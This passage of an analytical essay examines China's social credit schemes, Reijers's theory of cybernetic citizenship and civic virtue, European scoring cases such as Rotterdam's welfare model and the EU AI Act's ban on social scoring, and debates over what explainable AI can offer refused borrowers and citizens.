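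### Can a system steer people who have not noticed it?

Surveys suggest that most people barely noticed government scoring even before it shrank. *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, published by MERICS, a German think tank on China, reports on 2,209 internet users surveyed between February and April 2018. More than 80 per cent used a commercial scheme, most often Alibaba's Sesame Credit. But only 7 per cent knew that they were in a local government scheme, according to survey results in Good Authority, a political science publication. They reported changing their behaviour in only a few areas, such as online shopping and obeying traffic rules. Although these are self-reports, they fit poorly with the idea that scores had reshaped civic life.

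Approval is harder to interpret. An earlier study from the Free University of Berlin found that 80 per cent of Chinese respondents approved of social credit. In MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020), between 41 and 57 per cent of students from China approved, depending on the measure, compared with at most 19 per cent of German students. Some of this support depends on what people have heard. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* reports an experiment in which telling students at elite Chinese universities about the system's repressive potential lowered support by 12 per cent. Only 2.8 per cent of 650 state media reports had portrayed the system negatively.

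### The passport argument

Because the projects are still so loosely connected, Reijers and his co-authors rely on the sociologist John Torpey's history of the passport, from which they conclude that a technical system can start out fractured and ineffective and still tend towards consolidation.

One successful technology can't establish this, because people rarely write histories of the ones that failed. Even the passport is an imperfect example, since European states relaxed passport controls for much of the nineteenth century and the First World War brought them back. The emergency in China had a different result. Local governments widened their schemes during the pandemic, and the central government then reined them in. Since then, China has mostly consolidated the enforcement of laws, with more uniform rules for blacklists and for clearing records.

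The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer offers a version of the argument that fits recent events better. In *Smart Regulation, Smart Society, Smart Courts, and Smart Party* (Backer, 2025), he argues that the single comprehensive project broke up as officials competed for control of data, algorithms and punishments, while its techniques spread into "smart" cities and courts. The Party may have to develop these parts separately before it can coordinate them. Backer could be right, but almost any fragmented system can be described as an early stage of a unified one. A better test is whether agencies start to link these systems' records on each individual and attach consequences to the combined record. Sharing data by default brings China closer to that, but the limits on what local governments may evaluate do not.

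### Are democracies moving the same way?

In their 2021 paper, Orgad and Reijers warned that similar patterns were "mushrooming" in liberal democracies. Orgad had already given examples in his 2019 essay, including the Israeli army, which gives conscripts a score from 41 to 56 that influences where they serve and can affect their later careers.

Even so, Orgad saw four differences from China. Western ratings are mostly voluntary. They apply to people as drivers or customers, so the consequences usually stay in one area of life. No central database joins public and private records, whereas he expected China's system to join them. Finally, someone who loses access to Uber can take a bus, whereas Chinese restrictions can affect fundamental rights such as education or freedom of movement; people in democracies can also challenge a score in court or vote against the system. Orgad still concluded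 that the difference was one of degree, and that theorists should work out what a democratic version would look like. His view is milder than that of Reijers, who objects to scores that rate the whole person.

The 2021 paper reduced the comparison to three standards: how much of life a system covers, who runs it and how centrally, and whether it operates in a democracy. It dropped consent as a separate standard, which makes sense because people often can't opt out of public systems in democracies either. The third standard concerns the institutions around a score, which affect whether people can contest a decision. But the same formula could produce the same unfair result whether or not the state is democratic.

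Backer questioned this contrast in his January 2022 response to the paper, *Liberal Democratic Engagement With Chinese Social Credit*. He argued that all societies try to make the perfect citizen. Liberal democracies leave much of this task to markets and private institutions, which preserves the idea that the state stays out of it, whereas a Leninist party openly treats it as a duty. His argument is a useful warning against looking only at governments, but it doesn't make private and state control equivalent, because a shop that bans a customer can't stop them from leaving the country.

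The clearest European example that Reijers and his co-authors give is Cascais, a town in Portugal. In their 2022 description, residents earned points for deeds listed in a municipal catalogue, such as buying local products, adopting an animal or helping older people, and exchanged them for rewards like museum tickets or public transport. The town recorded residents' conduct, valued it according to official aims and fed the result back to them. But taking part was voluntary, and residents without points missed out only on the rewards. In 2019 China told its cities to use points only for rewards, so the surviving Chinese schemes should now look more like the one in Cascais.

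Rotterdam's welfare system had far more serious consequences. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine-learning model to estimate which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients were most likely to be breaking the rules. A high score could lead to an investigation, and people could lose money they needed for rent and food. In 2023, journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published an analysis of the model, which found that it used 315 inputs, including age, sex and command of Dutch. The city had trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations. It suspended the model in 2021, after its auditors warned of possible bias.

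Two of Orgad's differences almost disappear here, because recipients had no real choice and the benefits were essential. But the model did little to steer people's behaviour, since they did not know their scores and could not change factors such as their age. Like the tax office's risk scores, this was not cybernetic citizenship in the full sense. It probably did more harm than anything in Cascais, though, so how well a system fits the concept is a poor guide to how much it hurts people.

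SyRI, a Dutch national system for detecting fraud, came closer to the description because it could combine 17 categories of data from different agencies. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life. This supports Orgad's point about judicial review, although the court acted only after the government had used the system.

### What the European ban covers

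The European Union's AI Act has banned some social scoring by companies and public authorities since 2 February 2025. The ban applies to AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known or predicted personal characteristics. Using such a score is illegal if it leads to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

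In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission says it is likely to be illegal for a welfare agency to predict fraud from data such as a spouse's nationality or whether someone has an internet connection. The Commission leaves room for scoring that serves a specific lawful purpose and uses relevant data, as ordinary credit scoring can. Preferential treatment can also fall under the ban if it leaves other people worse off.

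Rotterdam's model would be a borderline case. It was clearly an AI system, but much of its data came from the welfare office's own files, so a court might have to decide whether the resulting investigations were justified and proportionate. Cascais's scheme would almost certainly not be covered, since a catalogue with fixed points need not involve AI and museum tickets are a minor benefit.

The Act might not cover a copy of Meritown either, because it excludes software that only applies rules written by people. Meritown had 389 such rules, and neighbourhood staff reported much of the everyday behaviour. If a European city adopted the same scheme without machine learning, its opponents would probably have to rely on data protection law and constitutional rights.

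## What Reijers asks of government by AI

Cybernetic citizenship does not require AI, since officials can steer people with a printed catalogue of good deeds or a set of linked blacklists. But *The rise of cybernetic citizenship* counts machine learning as recursive feedback. It also suggested that everyday sensors might soon send data to national systems and global platforms, which would use AI to sort citizens by their current or future activities, moods and behaviour.

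According to the article, the standard for judging citizens can come from a list that officials wrote beforehand, or it can emerge from patterns in the data. The article gives this difference little attention, but it affects what a citizen can object to. A resident can read a list and complain that it values adopting a dog above visiting a lonely neighbour. Nobody wrote down the pattern that a machine-learning model finds, and a predicted mood is much harder to dispute than an unpaid fine. Yet the article does not call for AI decisions to be explained, and it says little about what a good system would look like. Reijers has tried to set out a standard for such a system in his later work.

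### Three kinds of civic virtue

Reijers's first step, in *Technology and Civic Virtue* (2023), was to propose civic virtue as the link between individuals and political institutions. Virtue ethics seems a natural way to judge risk scores, predictive policing and social credit, because they all target individuals and may affect their character. But Reijers agrees with critics that virtue ethicists of technology have concentrated on individuals and neglected political institutions. He divides civic virtue into three kinds, which he set out in more detail in a lecture, *Civic Virtue and Digital Technology* (2024).

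*Past-oriented* civic virtue concerns reputation. People remember how others behaved and respond in kind, which teaches citizens to act in line with the community's aims. Reijers takes the idea from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who calls the mechanism an "intangible hand" because it works without anyone directing it. Online reputation systems, such as eBay's ratings, imitate this mechanism, but somebody designs and manages them. Reijers therefore sees a threat of domination, which for Pettit means being subject to another's arbitrary power. For instance, a seller might lose customers because the company changed its rating formula.

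*Present-oriented* civic virtue concerns the internal goods of shared practices. Citizens acquire it by taking part in those practices and learning their standards of excellence, with help from civic education. Reijers's example is social credit, which he connects with former Chinese leader Jiang Zemin's call to rule the nation with virtue. He repeats his objection that social credit makes people pursue external rewards, and he calls the threat conformism.

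*Future-oriented* civic virtue is the capacity to begin something new with other people in public. Citizens can develop it only through political action, although laws and public spaces help to sustain it. Reijers's example is open-source politics, which he associates with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and in which people use decentralised systems to make decisions together. He objects that such systems still use cybernetic feedback, such as ranking, which interferes with political initiative and results in what he calls "a-political action". If a platform puts the most popular proposals first, for example, residents may learn to write proposals that rank well, and an unusual but good idea may never be considered.

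This account softens the 2022 contrast between excellence and effectiveness. The 2022 article used "past-oriented" to criticize metrics, but this account treats past-oriented conduct as a civic virtue in its own right. A trader who keeps her promises partly to protect her good name is being a good citizen, and a rating system wrongs her only if someone can use it to dominate her. But the verdict on social credit has hardly changed.

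Following the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's account of time, Reijers also insists that no kind of civic virtue can be reduced to another. This makes his theory richer, but it leaves open what to do when the kinds conflict. A whistleblower's act of political courage may ruin her reputation among colleagues, and a system that tracks reputation will count this against her.

### From opaque models to bad government

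*AI Explainability, Temporality, and Civic Virtue* (Reijers, Matzner and colleagues, 2024) discusses explainable AI, the methods meant to let people understand why an AI system gave a particular output. It borrows three kinds of argument from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. Forensic argument explains what happened and needs historical proof. Epideictic argument explains why someone deserves honour or blame. Deliberative argument is about what a community should do and needs political vision and conviction.

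On this view, the explanation people are owed depends on the AI system. A credit score builds a reputation from past events, so its explanation must offer evidence about those events. Explanations of AI that helps thousands of people deliberate online must meet a higher standard, because that AI affects what they decide to do together. The conclusion is that explanation requirements should become stricter as AI moves further into politics, though not every decision needs an explanation.

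*Civic Vice in Digital Governance* (Reijers, 2025) tests these ideas on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch government accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and treated dual nationality as a risk factor, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Reijers argues that a full explanation of what happened must include moral dispositions as well as people's intentions and the structure of the system. He identifies three civic vices: servility, presumptuousness and political recalcitrance. In the ordinary sense of these words, a parent has become servile if she repays money she does not owe because arguing seems hopeless, and an official is presumptuous if he takes a missing form as proof of fraud. Recalcitrance would be a stubborn refusal to cooperate, perhaps by people who no longer trust any public agency.

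Reijers thinks explainability can counter these vices, but only if it deals with public governance as a whole and not just with opaque models. The history of the scandal supports him. Erasmus Magazine's *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021) describes two-branch decision trees that sorted parents by whether they had provided correct information. Those who had not were treated as fraudsters and received a fixed penalty, even if they had simply forgotten something. The trees were easy to follow, but an accurate explanation, such as "You left out a document, so you must repay the money", would not have helped the parents.

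The failure also went beyond the tax office. A parliamentary committee found that the Council of State, the highest administrative court, had approved the all-or-nothing approach for years despite knowing its "disastrous consequences", as NL Times reported in *Fraud witch hunt report* (2024). Parliament had passed the flawed laws and failed to correct them.

The committee's 500-page report is a rough example of an explanation of governance as a whole. It showed how ministers, judges and members of parliament had each contributed, but it came years too late for the families. To be useful to a parent, such an explanation would have to come with the decision and include who made the rule, what it was for and who could grant an exception. Providing this is a public agency's duty, and better software would do little to fulfil it.

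### Explanation as rhetoric

Some critics suspect that explainable AI is only a way to make people accept decisions. In *Explainable AI as a Rhetorical Technology* (Reijers, 2026), Reijers accepts that explainable AI is rhetorical but denies that this makes it bad. Plato attacked rhetoric, while Aristotle defended its place in political life. Reijers treats rhetoric as both a poison and a cure. In his view, whether an explanation helps depends on whether it cultivates the civic virtues that suit its setting.

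Reijers considers three settings, three examples and three dangers. The order in which he lists them suggests that he pairs the court with predictive policing and domination, the public event with credit scoring and conformism, and the assembly with prediction markets and political recalcitrance.

The pairings make sense. If police search a man because a model rated him a likely offender, he needs to know which facts about his past led to the rating, much as a defendant needs to know the evidence. If the officer can only point to a high score, that explanation adds authority to the search without giving the man any facts he can dispute.

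In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. Suppose a city uses one to choose between two transport plans. The price may show which plan is more likely to cut traffic, but residents also need reasons for caring more about traffic than about, for example, cheap fares. If residents hear only the odds, opponents may reject the decision and supporters may refuse to discuss it.

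The critics' suspicion is reasonable, because designers have begun to treat explanation openly as persuasion. *Rhetorical XAI* (Liu, Su and Lease, 2025) explores how rhetorical design could help explain an AI system's benefits as well as its use. This could be harmless in a product that people are free to reject, but in a welfare office a persuasive account of the system's benefits might leave a claimant more trusting and no better able to challenge a mistake. The explanation would fail Reijers's test if it made her more servile.

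### What a refused borrower needs

The classification of credit scoring seems to have changed between the two papers. In 2024 Reijers and his colleagues treated it as forensic, whereas the 2026 paper treats it as a matter of praise and blame. Both descriptions fit, because a lender looks at what someone did and then judges how far to trust them. A good explanation therefore has to let the borrower challenge both the facts and the judgment.

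A deliberately crude lending rule in Scott Robbins's *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025) shows what this involves. The lender approves anyone who earns more than 5,000 euros a month, or more than 3,000 with no debt, and rejects everyone else. Suppose a woman earns 3,400 euros and her file shows a debt of 200. The lender refuses her and tells her exactly how it applied the rule.

She can now check the file. If she has repaid the debt, she can prove it, and the corrected record gets her the loan. If she still owes the money, she knows that paying it off would change the lender's decision. She can also ask why a debt of 200 euros counts as much as one of 20,000. Only this question challenges the lender's rule, and asking it does her little good unless somebody has to answer and can change the rule.

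Real borrowers often get much less. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* describes how Bank of America refused a credit card to Joseph, a Californian, despite his excellent credit score of 820. American law requires lenders to give "specific reasons" for a refusal. The bank wrote to Joseph that it had based its decision partly on a score from another company, SageStream, but SageStream gave him no satisfactory account of how it had calculated that score. Its model was a neural network trained on data that included phone and utility accounts and payday loans. Joseph therefore had a reason in the legal sense but could not tell which record to check.

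Technical explanations may not fill the gap. SHAP, a popular method, uses game theory to divide a prediction among a model's inputs. Suppose a model gives the average applicant an 80 per cent chance of repaying and gives this borrower 55 per cent. SHAP might attribute a loss of 15 points to a late phone bill, a loss of 12 to a recent payday loan and a gain of 2 to her income, which together make up the difference of 25. Each figure is the average change in the prediction when that input is added to different combinations of the others, so removing the phone bill wouldn't necessarily raise her chance by 15 points. The figures also don't show whether the bill was really late or why a phone bill should count. *Rationalization for explainable NLP*, a survey of explanation methods for language systems, concludes that giving SHAP values to a refused loan applicant is "not very meaningful".

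### Can anyone check the explanation?

Robbins goes further and argues that such after-the-fact explanations have no ethical value. He reasons that people don't need the explanation if they can check the output independently. A doctor who can confirm a suspected skin cancer with a biopsy has no ethical need to know which edge pattern the model detected. Robbins's article appeared in a journal collection that Reijers co-edited, but it does not discuss Reijers's work.

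Other outputs, such as the choice of the best job candidate, have no independent test. People need to judge the considerations behind the choice, but Robbins thinks the available methods cannot reliably reveal them. Machine learning is useful because it finds patterns that people can't put into words, so nobody can check whether an explanation in words matches those patterns. A lender might see that its model did not use race and still miss some combination of address, name and other details that stands in for race. Robbins compares these methods to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to the hiring committee's members.

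*Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, had made the related complaint that the methods come with useful guarantees only in simple cases where people hardly need explanations.

This is a serious problem for anyone who expects explainable AI to certify that a decision was fair, but less so for the more limited forensic use. Even if nobody can verify the whole translation, the borrower can check whether she paid her phone bill on time, and the lender can run the model again with the corrected record. If the result changes, the explanation has given her something of ethical value, which Robbins is wrong to say never happens. But the second run won't expose a hidden proxy for race, and if the result stays the same, she still won't know why.

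Robbins's remedy is to avoid opaque models wherever people need to understand the decision. This seems right for public agencies, at least when the decision affects someone's income or freedom. It would also make Reijers's forensic requirements much easier to meet. But it would not have protected the Dutch parents from a transparent model, such as a simple decision tree.

### When the harm comes from the incentive

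Suppose a lender explains its score perfectly and never makes a factual mistake. Borrowers learn that they lose points for paying phone bills late and gain some for staying at one address. If landlords and employers start to use the same score, people have good reason to arrange more of their lives around it, and a clear explanation makes this easier. As in the Munich trust game, feedback works better when people understand it, so explaining it can also increase the harm if the feedback itself is harmful.

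Explanation can therefore remedy harms that come from secrecy, such as false records and arbitrary decisions that nobody has to defend. It can't make a penalty proportionate or give people an internal reason to do what a score already rewards. Reijers can rightly reply that an explanation which encourages conformism fails his test, but the test only identifies the problem. Solving it would require changing the incentive, for instance by barring landlords and employers from using a lender's score.

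Explanation can still help indirectly, because people can learn from it what they need to change. Critics of Suzhou's Civilization Code understood it well enough to stop it. But the judges of the Dutch Council of State also understood the rule before them, and they upheld it for years.
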